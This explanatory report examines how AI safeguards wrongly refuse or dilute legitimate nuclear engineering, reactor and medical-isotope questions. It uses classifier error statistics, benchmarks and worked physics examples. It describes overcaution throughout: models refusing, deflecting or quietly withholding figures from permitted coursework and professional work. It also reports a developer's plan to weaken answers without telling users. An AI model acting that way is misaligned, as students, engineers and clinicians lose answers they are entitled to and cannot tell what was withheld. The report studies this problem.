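# Costs of AI over-refusal for nuclear engineering education, reactor research and nuclear medicine

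## What is over-refusal, and which nuclear questions does it put at risk?

Over-refusal is the tendency of an AI system to decline a legitimate request, or to weaken its answer, because the request resembles a harmful one. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse requests for help with weapons. They often add separate filters that check what users type and what the models write. Nuclear weapons are a high priority for these safeguards. But people also use nuclear physics to run power stations and make drugs that show tumours on scans, and undergraduates study it in their courses. Safeguards against weapons development can block legitimate requests from these people too.

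A stock example of over-refusal in the research literature is a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program written in the language Python. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that the question is worded like a harmful one, and that training a model to reject more of the truly harmful requests may also make it reject more of these look-alikes.

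### One question answered three ways

Take a question from an early reactor physics course: why would a reactor be uncontrollable without delayed neutrons?

A full answer goes roughly like this. When a uranium atom splits, it throws off neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. In a water-cooled reactor about a ten-thousandth of a second passes between one generation of neutrons and the next. Suppose each generation is a tenth of one per cent larger than the last. Power then grows by a factor of about 2.7 every

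0.0001 s ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 s,

which comes to a factor of more than 20,000 in a single second. No control rod moves that fast. What rescues the situation is that about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late, because they come from fragments that take seconds or tens of seconds to decay. Those few stragglers stretch the average gap between generations to nearly a tenth of a second, and the same small surplus now needs something like a minute to multiply the power by 2.7. An operator can handle a minute.

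A diluted answer looks cooperative but leaves out the detail the user needed. Here it might run: delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction and make the reactor easier to control, reactor operation is a complex and regulated subject, and a qualified instructor can explain more. All of that is true, and the student still can't do the problem. A refusal is simpler. The model replies that it cannot discuss nuclear chain reactions. (All three replies are invented for illustration.)

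Researchers have begun to measure partial refusals as well as complete ones. An appendix to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives a scale that scores a complete refusal 0, a heavily hedged or indirect answer 50 and a direct answer 100. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so a diluted answer with no visible hedging could score close to 100. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to capturing such answers with its "deflects" category, which covers replies that offer only something generic and high-level or change the subject. The paper distinguishes deflection from refusal due to lack of information. This distinction will be hard to apply, because a model may give the same vague paragraph whether it lacks the delayed-neutron fraction or is withholding it.

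Two more terms come from the testing of filters. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard treats this way:

false-positive rate = harmless requests treated as harmful ÷ all harmless requests.

If 1,000 students each ask one coursework question and a filter stops 20 of them, the over-refusal rate is 2%. People can easily confuse this with the share of stopped requests that were harmless, which can be very high even when the over-refusal rate is low. If a would-be bomb-maker also asks a question and the filter stops it, 20 of the 21 stopped requests were harmless.

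Safety systems sometimes mistake harmless conversations for nuclear risks. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. In use, it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A later review step that looked at several flagged conversations together cleared them.

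Some refusals are correct. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biology research prompts, includes 15 control requests that a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Over-refusal means refusing requests that, unlike these, a model should answer.

### What people in four fields ask

Most of the questions at risk come from four fields. The examples are illustrations, and we based them on published job duties and textbook exercises, not on chat logs.

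Reactor physics is the study of how neutrons travel through fuel, coolant and control rods, and how many cause another fission. A student might ask how much a control rod slows the reaction as it slides into the core. A designer might ask how the fuel's composition changes over three years of operation, including how much plutonium builds up. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions from Los Alamos National Laboratory, includes another typical question, about how much natural uranium it takes to make a given amount of enriched fuel.

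Criticality safety engineers make sure that nuclear material outside a reactor, such as in a storage rack, lorry or processing tank, never goes critical. Criticality is the state in which a chain reaction just sustains itself. The engineers ask how far apart racks of fresh fuel should stand in case the room floods, whether the boron panels in a storage pool will still absorb enough neutrons after thirty years, and how well a computer code reproduces published experiments on similar material. Of the four fields, this one probably sounds worst to an outsider, because its engineers have to work out when uranium or plutonium would go critical in order to stay well clear of those conditions.

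Isotope production means making radioactive atoms by irradiating a target in a reactor or accelerator beam and then chemically separating the product. Producers want to know how long to irradiate a target before the product decays as fast as it forms, which unwanted isotopes will form with it, and how much lead shielding workers need. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists dose and shielding calculations for medical isotopes among the ordinary duties of nuclear engineers.

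Dosimetry is the calculation or measurement of the radiation energy absorbed by tissue. In a hospital the questions are concrete. What dose will a patient's kidneys receive over a course of treatment with lutetium-177, a radioactive metal used against some cancers? How long should someone treated with radioactive iodine sleep apart from a small child? If a syringe of technetium-99m, the workhorse of medical imaging, was at full strength at eight in the morning, how much is left at two? (Half. Its half-life is six hours.)

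### Why these questions resemble weapons questions

Some nuclear questions are at risk of over-refusal partly because their vocabulary sounds dangerous. "Going critical" suggests a disaster in everyday English, but to a reactor engineer it means that the reactor works. Wade (2026), in *US Nuclear Pilot Program Notches Second Reactor Breakthrough*, explained the term to newspaper readers as a self-sustaining chain reaction that lets a reactor release energy steadily. The US Department of Energy, in *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026), congratulated the company Oklo on reaching that point with a test reactor in Texas, the fifth such success of the summer. The reactor is meant to prepare for a commercial version that will make isotopes for medicine, among other uses. Other terms can be misread in the same way. Enrichment, which raises the share of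 uranium-235, is a step towards most power-station fuel as well as towards a bomb. Plutonium forms in any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel. A neutron source helps to start a reactor and calibrate detectors, but the phrase also appears in histories of the bomb.

Models can learn in training to associate innocent wording with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes removing only the openly harmful words from a harmful training example and calls the innocent wording that remains a "refusal trigger". In the model's internal representations, the benign questions it rejected lay closer to these triggers than the benign questions it accepted. If "for a weapon" is removed from a request about enriching uranium for a weapon, what remains could be a chapter heading in a textbook. Nuclear vocabulary probably works as a trigger too, though this is an inference from the general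 mechanism.

The other part is the physics itself. Once a reader understands that Python is a programming language, nothing harmful is left in the question, but understanding a question about neutron multiplication doesn't rule out harm, because the same basic theory describes neutrons in a power reactor, a shipping cask and a warhead. Nuclear knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that reads more carefully will therefore fix only some of the errors. Axios described the remaining difficulty in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), writing that an AI provider can struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to learn how to build a bomb.

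The risk of answering a nuclear question depends on whether the knowledge is already public, and much of it is. Yuchi and colleagues drew all their questions from one ordinary textbook, *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*. Fission, neutron behaviour, the principles of enrichment, reactor control, shielding and dose are standard teaching material.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in the wording given by the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, classifies information on three things: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Read literally, that would cover a power station, but the Act excludes anything the government has declassified, including the physics of ordinary civilian reactors. Companies may also need permission to share some unclassified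 know-how abroad, for instance on reprocessing spent fuel, although the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* place publicly available information and the results of fundamental research outside that rule.

A model could do harm even by repeating textbook material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from a team at Amazon, describes the concern that a model could spare a non-expert the time, skill and judgement needed to turn scattered public facts into a workable plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The concern is fair, so the public availability of information can't settle every case. But it applies much more strongly to a long exchange that assembles a plan than to a single question about delayed neutrons.

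### Who may bear the cost

Students and their teachers are the smallest of the three groups that over-refusal could harm. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Nuclear engineering degrees decrease to lowest level in more than a decade* (2024) reports on a survey of 34 US universities, which had about 1,470 third- and fourth-year undergraduates in nuclear engineering and about 1,590 graduate students in autumn 2022. That year they awarded 454 bachelor's degrees, 267 master's degrees and 208 doctorates. These are still the latest national figures, but they are probably too low now. Kansas State University relaunched its nuclear engineering major and immediately drew more than 50 students, according to KMUW (2026), a Kansas public radio station, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Undergraduate Student Enrollment* records its largest ever incoming class in autumn 2025.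 The survey also excludes people who study the same material in physics or radiography courses.

Reactor researchers and small companies are harder to count, because no official category matches them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16,600 nuclear engineering jobs in the United States in 2025. About a fifth of those, or some 3,300, were in research and development services, and another 15% were in engineering services. One way to gauge the number of companies is to count reactor designs. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) tracks 129 designs for small modular reactors worldwide. It publishes details of 79, and roughly 25 more are under development by firms that asked to stay off the public list. Most of the rest have stalled or ended. *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* lists ten companies, most of them young, that the Department of Energy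 chose for its pilot reactor programme in 2025.

Another group is clinicians and isotope producers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nuclear Medicine Technologists*, counted 17,400 jobs in 2025 for the staff who prepare radioactive drugs and give them to patients, and 71% of those jobs were in hospitals. That count excludes the doctors who prescribe the drugs, the physicists who check the doses and the firms that make the isotopes. Some of those firms, such as Oklo, also belong to the previous group.

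The three US headcounts add up to about 37,000 people. This total is a rough measure of how many people could be affected. It does not show how many of them use AI models for technical work, or how many have ever had a request refused.

### What the existing tests measure

This subject is difficult mainly because few tests measure whether models wrongly refuse to help nuclear professionals, although many measure whether models help with weapons.

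Amazon's work focuses on harm, as is usual. Its threshold framework measures "uplift", the extra ability a non-expert gains from a model, in all four weapons domains. By one metric, material uplift appeared only in the radiological domain, which is a problem for nuclear medicine, which uses the same vocabulary. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes four automated tests of one product, including 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. None of the four tests covers nuclear topics, so even in testing for harm, nuclear questions get less automated testing than biology does.

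Tests for over-refusal are scarcer. *RefusalBench* put 141 biology research prompts to 19 models. The military paper presents a test set for refusals in its field, the first its researchers knew of. Nuclear engineering seems to have no public equivalent. The closest is Anthropic's test of its classifier, which produced no false positives on hundreds of synthetic prompts. Anthropic said one reason to avoid false positives was that an over-cautious system "might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework". The result is encouraging, but the prompts were clear-cut examples written for the test, and harder ones soon appeared in real traffic. The test also covered only that classifier, not refusals or diluted answers that come from the model's own training.

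*NuclearQAv2* has the right kind of questions for measuring over-refusal. Yuchi and colleagues put its 1,239 questions to nine models, and the best got about 79% right. But they marked each answer only as correct or incorrect. A model that declined one textbook question in twenty could score up to five percentage points lower, and readers couldn't tell from the scores that refusals were the cause.

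## How does an AI system come to decline or dilute an answer?

An AI system may apply several safeguards before it answers a question, and any of them can lead it to decline or dilute its answer to a harmless one. Suppose an engineer at a small reactor company asks a model how far the delayed-neutron fraction falls as plutonium builds up in the fuel over three years. Only about 0.2% of the neutrons from plutonium-239 fission are delayed, against 0.65% for uranium-235, so the average for the core gradually falls to roughly 0.5%, and the reactor then responds more sharply to the same disturbance. The question is routine, and the engineer needs the figure to design the control system, but the word "plutonium" could still trigger a safeguard.

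Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on what happens when a safeguard activates. This guidance deals mostly with biology and cybersecurity, so applying it to the engineer's question requires some inference.

### What can happen to the engineer's question

The model itself may refuse or dilute the answer. If it has learned in training to associate plutonium with refusing, an engineer who asks for a figure on plutonium's delayed neutrons gets something like "I can't help with that", or a paragraph on why delayed neutrons matter that leaves out the figure. The refusal delays the engineer by a few minutes, because they can reword the question or open a textbook. The paragraph may do more harm, since a student who doesn't know that a figure exists won't look for it. Software can miss both kinds of response, since even a refusal comes back as standard text when the model writes it itself,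 according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

Many systems also run the request past a safety classifier. When Claude's classifier stops a request, the reply comes back empty, usually with a label for the policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five labels. Four cover cyberattacks, biology, the development of competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and the fifth is a catch-all, "general_harms". None is called nuclear, although Anthropic has a nuclear classifier, so the engineer would probably see the catch-all label or none at all, and would learn little from either about what went wrong. Anthropic charges for these empty replies only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. The catch-all isn't one of them, so the engineer would pay nothing, but its exclusion suggests that harmless requests are blocked more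 often in this category.

At OpenAI, a blocked prompt can look like a technical fault. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, a developer posted an "invalid prompt" error that suggested trying a different prompt but didn't identify which part had caused the problem. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check can slow a reply down, and that the product may then withhold it. In another forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* (2026), a diabetes researcher complained of a delay at every turn of a conversation. This is one person's account, but a count of refusals would miss such delays.

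Another classifier can read the reply as the model writes it. The engineer's question might pass, but the answer could still be cut off partway, for example because it lists plutonium isotopes. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment and to delete or reword the turn that caused the stop, because otherwise the refusals continue. Someone two hours into a design discussion could therefore lose much more than one answer. These refusals also arrive as successful responses, which is a problem for automated work. A company that sends a thousand fuel questions overnight and checks only for errors would not find the gaps until somebody read the results.

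Instead of refusing a question, a system can pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The engineer still gets an answer, and for a textbook question it is probably right. But for about an hour after the switch, Anthropic's system sends later questions in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, so one mention of plutonium could lower the quality of answers to harder questions that follow. Anthropic's response format names the model that answered, but people don't always see it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Anthropic's coding tool recorded such switches only in a separate log, which testers of its model Claude Fable 5 had to search.

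A developer can also weaken answers without telling users. Anthropic planned to do this with Fable 5 for requests about building advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reported that the company backed down a day after the release, and Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted its apology and its promise to make the limits visible. The episode did not involve nuclear physics, but it shows that hidden weakening is a practical option for a developer. Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened have no reason to check it elsewhere.

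Finally, a company may review the account. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high level, it gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access. Firms that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of everyone, but OpenAI currently can't unblock an identifier. OpenAI says it may take these measures in biology and chemistry. If it did the same for nuclear topics, a five-person reactor company would have reason to worry, because its routine work involves discussing plutonium. Review can also correct mistakes, as when Anthropic's later check cleared the conversations about Middle East news.

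### Why a lower cut-off stops more harmless questions

A classifier gives each request or reply a score, for instance from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses a cut-off above which the system intervenes. The scores of harmful and harmless questions overlap, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. The invented numbers below assume 10,000 nuclear questions, of which 10 are harmful.

| Cut-off | Harmful questions stopped (of 10) | Harmless questions stopped (of 9,990) | False-positive rate |
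|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 200 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1,000 | 10% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks two more harmful questions and 180 more harmless ones, or 90 harmless questions for each harmful one. Lowering it further to 0.2 blocks one more harmful question and 800 more harmless ones. On these numbers, the second step makes sense only if letting one harmful question through is at least 800 times as bad as blocking one harmless question.

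Stopping a harmful question is very different from stopping a bomb, because most people who ask one could never build a weapon and some would find the same information in a library. Even with nuclear weapons at stake, the figure of 800 should therefore be compared only with the harm that the refusal prevents, which is far harder to estimate than the number of questions stopped.

An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly stopped most often. At a rate of 2%, someone who asks 20 questions has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly stopped at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), if the errors are random. They probably aren't, because a criticality safety engineer uses risky vocabulary all day and could trigger the filter constantly, while a student of heat transfer never triggers it.

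Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of biology questions that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. Retraining cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Some of that reduction may come from a classifier that distinguishes harmless questions from harmful ones more accurately, which wouldn't reduce safety, and some from a less cautious boundary, which might. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches harmful content but doesn't say how much it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from each.

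### Judging the reply instead of the request

For years OpenAI trained its models to judge each request and either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach was brittle. The OpenAI model o3, trained this way, fully answered a technical-sounding question about setting off fireworks from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information.

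Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for all its GPT-5 models in August 2025, judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises. For each reply it writes, one AI grader scores safety and another scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

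reward = helpfulness × safety.

A reply can earn helpfulness points without doing what the user asked, for example by suggesting a safer alternative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full answer to the engineer about delayed neutrons scores 1.0 for helpfulness, but the safety grader gives it only 0.5 because it discusses plutonium, so its reward is 0.5. A vague paragraph with a pointer to a textbook might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, and training would then favour it. If the grader correctly classifies the full answer as ordinary reactor physics and gives it 1.0 for safety, the full answer earns more. The method therefore doesn't eliminate false positives, but they now train the model to be vague rather than to refuse.

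Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's share of safe replies to dual-use prompts was 9 percentage points higher, and its safe replies were also more helpful. Since the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, the researchers trained a second pair that differed only in the safety method. Safety on dual-use prompts improved there too, but helpfulness on harmless and dual-use prompts rose only slightly. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale, because the model offered useful alternatives when it refused instead of only refusing.

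The helpfulness average, though, leaves out every reply that the grader judged unsafe. If o3 gave the engineer a full answer and the grader wrongly judged it unsafe, o3's average would exclude it. A partial answer from GPT-5 would count, and could score 3 out of 4. The average wouldn't show that the engineer was worse off with GPT-5's answer. A separate test partly addresses this, because human reviewers compared pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote which. They found GPT-5's more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%. But the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the reviewers, unlike the engineer, didn't need a missing number to do their jobs.

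Dilution is largely the intended result for questions that the graders treat as dual-use. Yuan and colleagues describe a move towards "non-actionable partial completions". When GPT-5 received the technical-sounding fireworks question, it withheld the values and named the relevant safety standards. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* also shows it offering a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. The reactor equivalent would be a formula for the average delayed-neutron fraction without the values needed to calculate it.

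Later models also seldom refuse ambiguous questions outright. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on 115 tasks, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious wording. In their replies to the ambiguous questions, the models refused about 2% of the time, answered only in general terms 22% of the time, and answered directly another 22%. In the other 54%, they replaced the request with a safer task and answered that in detail. Such a reply might serve the user well or fail to answer the question. For example, an engineer who asks about three-year-old fuel can't set the controls from an account of fresh fuel, however thorough.

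Vague answers weren't reliably safer either. An AI grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones and 19% of those that changed the task. This weakens the case for leaving out detail as a precaution, though it doesn't prove that vagueness is dangerous, because models may give high-level answers mainly to the riskier questions.

The measured loss of usefulness depends on how finely replies are graded. Where the replies to both versions of a task were safe, Uppaal and colleagues found that ambiguous wording lowered usefulness by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they derived this from a four-point grade, which can stay the same when a reply leaves out a number. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) used a finer measure in *Useless but Safe?*. For each of 398 questions that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, they wrote a checklist of the facts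 the user would need, 18 on average. GPT-5.4's first reply covered 31% of the list, or roughly six facts. When the question included its purpose, the reply covered 63%, or roughly eleven.

Some of that gap reflects missing context rather than withholding, because a model that hasn't been told about a marketing class can't tailor its answer to one. The questions were also chosen to sound bad, so the loss on a typical reactor question is probably smaller. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that models leave out a good deal of information they could have given. On ambiguous questions, partial answers seem to have replaced many refusals, and at OpenAI safe-completion is probably a large part of the reason. Neither benchmark reports separate results for nuclear questions, and neither covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

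### How people react to a refusal or a vague answer

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a full answer with four ways of holding back: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offers something related, and a diluted answer, termed "partial compliance". Of the four, users preferred the diluted answer.

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each put two questions to four chatbots and rated the prepared replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration, giving 3,840 ratings. For each question, they imagined an assigned motive. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be a humorist compiling a book or might want material to use against a particular group. Participants rated full answers highest. Among replies that withheld something, they clearly preferred partial compliance, which cut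 negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Giving a reason also helped, especially with transparency. The imagined motive made almost no difference, and whether the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most.

Models at the time rarely gave the kind of partial answer people liked. Zheng and colleagues looked at nine, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used it less often than the other ways of holding back. The reward models in the study, which score replies during training, often ranked it last. OpenAI's switch to safe-completion was a step toward what these users wanted.

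That preference is a poor guide for a reactor engineer. The participants were playing a part and had no task to finish, so a missing detail did not affect them and they had no need to notice it. Zheng and colleagues write that partial compliance creates "an illusion of compliance". A flat refusal is irritating, but the engineer then goes straight to a textbook, whereas a smooth paragraph without the number may lead them to stop searching.

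The engineer can write back, but the result depends heavily on what they say. In simulated conversations, Zheng and colleagues, in *Useless but Safe?*, found that explaining a legitimate purpose raised the share of needed facts in a reply by about 16 percentage points above the model's average, while complaining that the model was too cautious lowered it by 7 points. Developers have a reason to limit how much such explanations change a model's answers, since anyone can claim a good purpose. After the simulated users explained their purpose, the share of GPT-5.4's conversations with a harmful reply rose from 4% to 22%.

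## How often do AI systems wrongly decline nuclear questions?

Nobody has published a false-positive rate for the nuclear questions that real users ask. The existing evidence suggests that models rarely refuse plain textbook and exam questions outright. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to explain 3,578 questions written for US reactor operators, and only one request returned nothing. There is much less evidence on questions that sound more dangerous, such as those a criticality safety engineer might ask, and almost none on how often models give diluted answers.

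Only one developer, Anthropic, seems to have published error rates for a safeguard aimed at nuclear conversations.

### The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA

Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier in August 2025, together with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency's staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous information out of it. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, or signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. The announcement doesn't include the indicators, so outsiders can't check whether a question about plutonium building up in reactor fuel would match one.

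The NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from NNSA examples, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked that the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

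In the published results, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed. Axios first presented that 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and had to correct its story.

A flag from this classifier is also different from a refusal. Anthropic described the tool as an experimental addition that was "monitoring a percentage of Claude traffic". Monitoring means that the system labels a conversation so that a person or another program can review it later, and the user may notice nothing. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), a nuclear trade publication, reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations. The company could do that, since the classifier works in real time, but its announcement doesn't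 say that it does. The classifier's error rate therefore estimates how often harmless nuclear conversations would be flagged, and it would be a refusal rate only if Anthropic blocked flagged conversations.

In real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, which a later review cleared. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or how many harmless conversations the classifier correctly let through, so the false positive rate can't be calculated from this episode. The episode is mildly reassuring for students because the flagged conversations were openly about nuclear weapons, unlike a question about delayed neutrons. But Anthropic gives it as only one example and doesn't report how the classifier handled conversations with engineers or doctors.

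The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is evidence about detection, but it is little evidence about false positives.

Anthropic seems to have published no new error rates for its nuclear classifier since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety report from June, describes several new classifiers, none of them nuclear. The older classifier may still be one of the company's standard safeguards, but the system card doesn't confirm this or specify whether a nuclear flag can now block an answer.

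Anthropic had also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers. The Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) covers the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials. It lists keyword-flagging classifiers as one possible safeguard, but gives no error rates and describes substantial uncertainty about which further measures the field needs. Classifiers that rely on keywords alone would probably flag much ordinary nuclear work. The experts the Forum consulted worried most about theft of material and sabotage of plants. If developers build safeguards around those worries, the safeguards could treat reactor engineers' questions about plant layouts and control systems as sensitive.

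### How much zero false positives can prove

Zero false positives is a strong result if the test contained thousands of harmless prompts, and a weak one if it contained a few dozen. Anthropic didn't publish the number, but its percentages are enough to estimate it. The errors were all missed harmful prompts. They made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so

share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%.

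If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and only 81 were harmless. (The percentages fit a slightly larger test even better. With 12 misses among 231 harmful prompts, plus 85 harmless ones, all three published figures come out right. The conclusion hardly changes.)

Now suppose that the classifier's true false-positive rate is p. The chance that it passes 81 harmless prompts without a single error is (1 − p)⁸¹. At a true rate of 1% that chance is 44%, so a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have got a perfect result almost half the time. At 3.7% the chance falls to about 5%, which is where statisticians usually stop treating a rate as plausible. There is a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. After no errors in n trials, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ n:

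3 ÷ 81 ≈ 3.7%.

The test results are therefore compatible with a true rate of wrongful refusal anywhere from zero to nearly 4%. The upper limit is higher for a single field. Anthropic says that the harmless prompts cover energy, medicine and policy. If the 81 prompts were divided evenly among these fields, 27 were about medicine, and finding no wrongful refusals in 27 prompts can't rule out a rate of about 11%.

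Even these limits assume that the harmless prompts were a fair sample of what people ask, and they probably weren't, since they were clear-cut examples. The classifier was also repeatedly tested and adjusted, and a classifier tuned until it handles a set of prompts correctly will do better on those prompts than on new ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether the published figures come from new ones. The true rate of wrongful refusals could still well be a small fraction of one per cent, but a test with 81 harmless prompts can't distinguish that from a rate that would trouble a working engineer every week.

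### Why most flags could still be wrong

Harmful nuclear conversations made up almost three quarters of the test but are probably very rare in real use. When they are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged conversations are harmless.

The table below uses a hypothetical 100,000 nuclear conversations. It applies the published detection rate of 94.8% and assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, which is consistent with the test results.

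| Share of conversations that are harmful | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of flags that are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 in 100 (as in the test) | 69,204 | 270 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 948 | 990 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |

Every row uses the same classifier, but the share of harmful conversations varies, which changes how likely a flag is to be correct. In the test mix, a flag is almost certainly correct. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, ten out of eleven flagged conversations are harmless.

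Most of the news coverage quoted accuracy, which is even less informative here. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every harmful conversation.

Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare on its systems. That doesn't settle which row of the table is closest to reality. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report's seven categories, listed in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), include conventional weapons and biological misuse but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic may have found no serious nuclear cases in that time, or it may pass such cases to the government without reporting them publicly. The first explanation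 would suggest that reality is close to the bottom rows of the table, or below them.

For the people affected, what happens after a flag matters more than the 91%. In that row, the system flags 999 of 99,900 harmless conversations. If it only monitors, the extra work falls mainly on Anthropic, which has to sort about 1,100 flags to find the 95 harmful conversations. Anthropic later reviews several flagged conversations together, which is a sensible way to handle that problem. If this review cleared 95% of the flagged harmless conversations and kept all the harmful ones, about 50 harmless conversations would remain alongside the 95 harmful ones, and a person could read them all in a day or two.

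If the system refuses as soon as it flags a question, 999 people lose an answer, and a review that clears them the next day comes too late for the homework or the shielding calculation. The good result on the Middle East conversations therefore can't be assumed to hold for a blocking filter, which would need a low false-positive rate when the question is asked. For half the flags in the third row to be right, that rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test roughly 3,000 harmless prompts without a false positive to demonstrate this, about 37 times as many as Anthropic seems to have used.

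### Textbook questions

Yuchi and colleagues put the 1,239 textbook questions in *NuclearQAv2*, the Los Alamos test from June 2026, to each of the nine models three times. Of the questions, 750 are true-or-false or yes-or-no, 206 need a number, and 283 need a word or short phrase, such as "isotopes" for nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons.

| Model | Yes/no | Numeric | Short phrase | All questions |
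|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 72% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 67% | 82% | 78% |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79% | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 62% |
| Nova Pro | 57% | 58% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 3% | 52% | 35% |

*NuclearQAv2* doesn't count refusals separately, but if it scored them as errors, a model's error rate is the upper limit on its refusal rate. That limit would be about 21%, or roughly 257 questions, for gpt-oss-120B, the best model overall, and 18% for GPT-5.2 on short-phrase questions.

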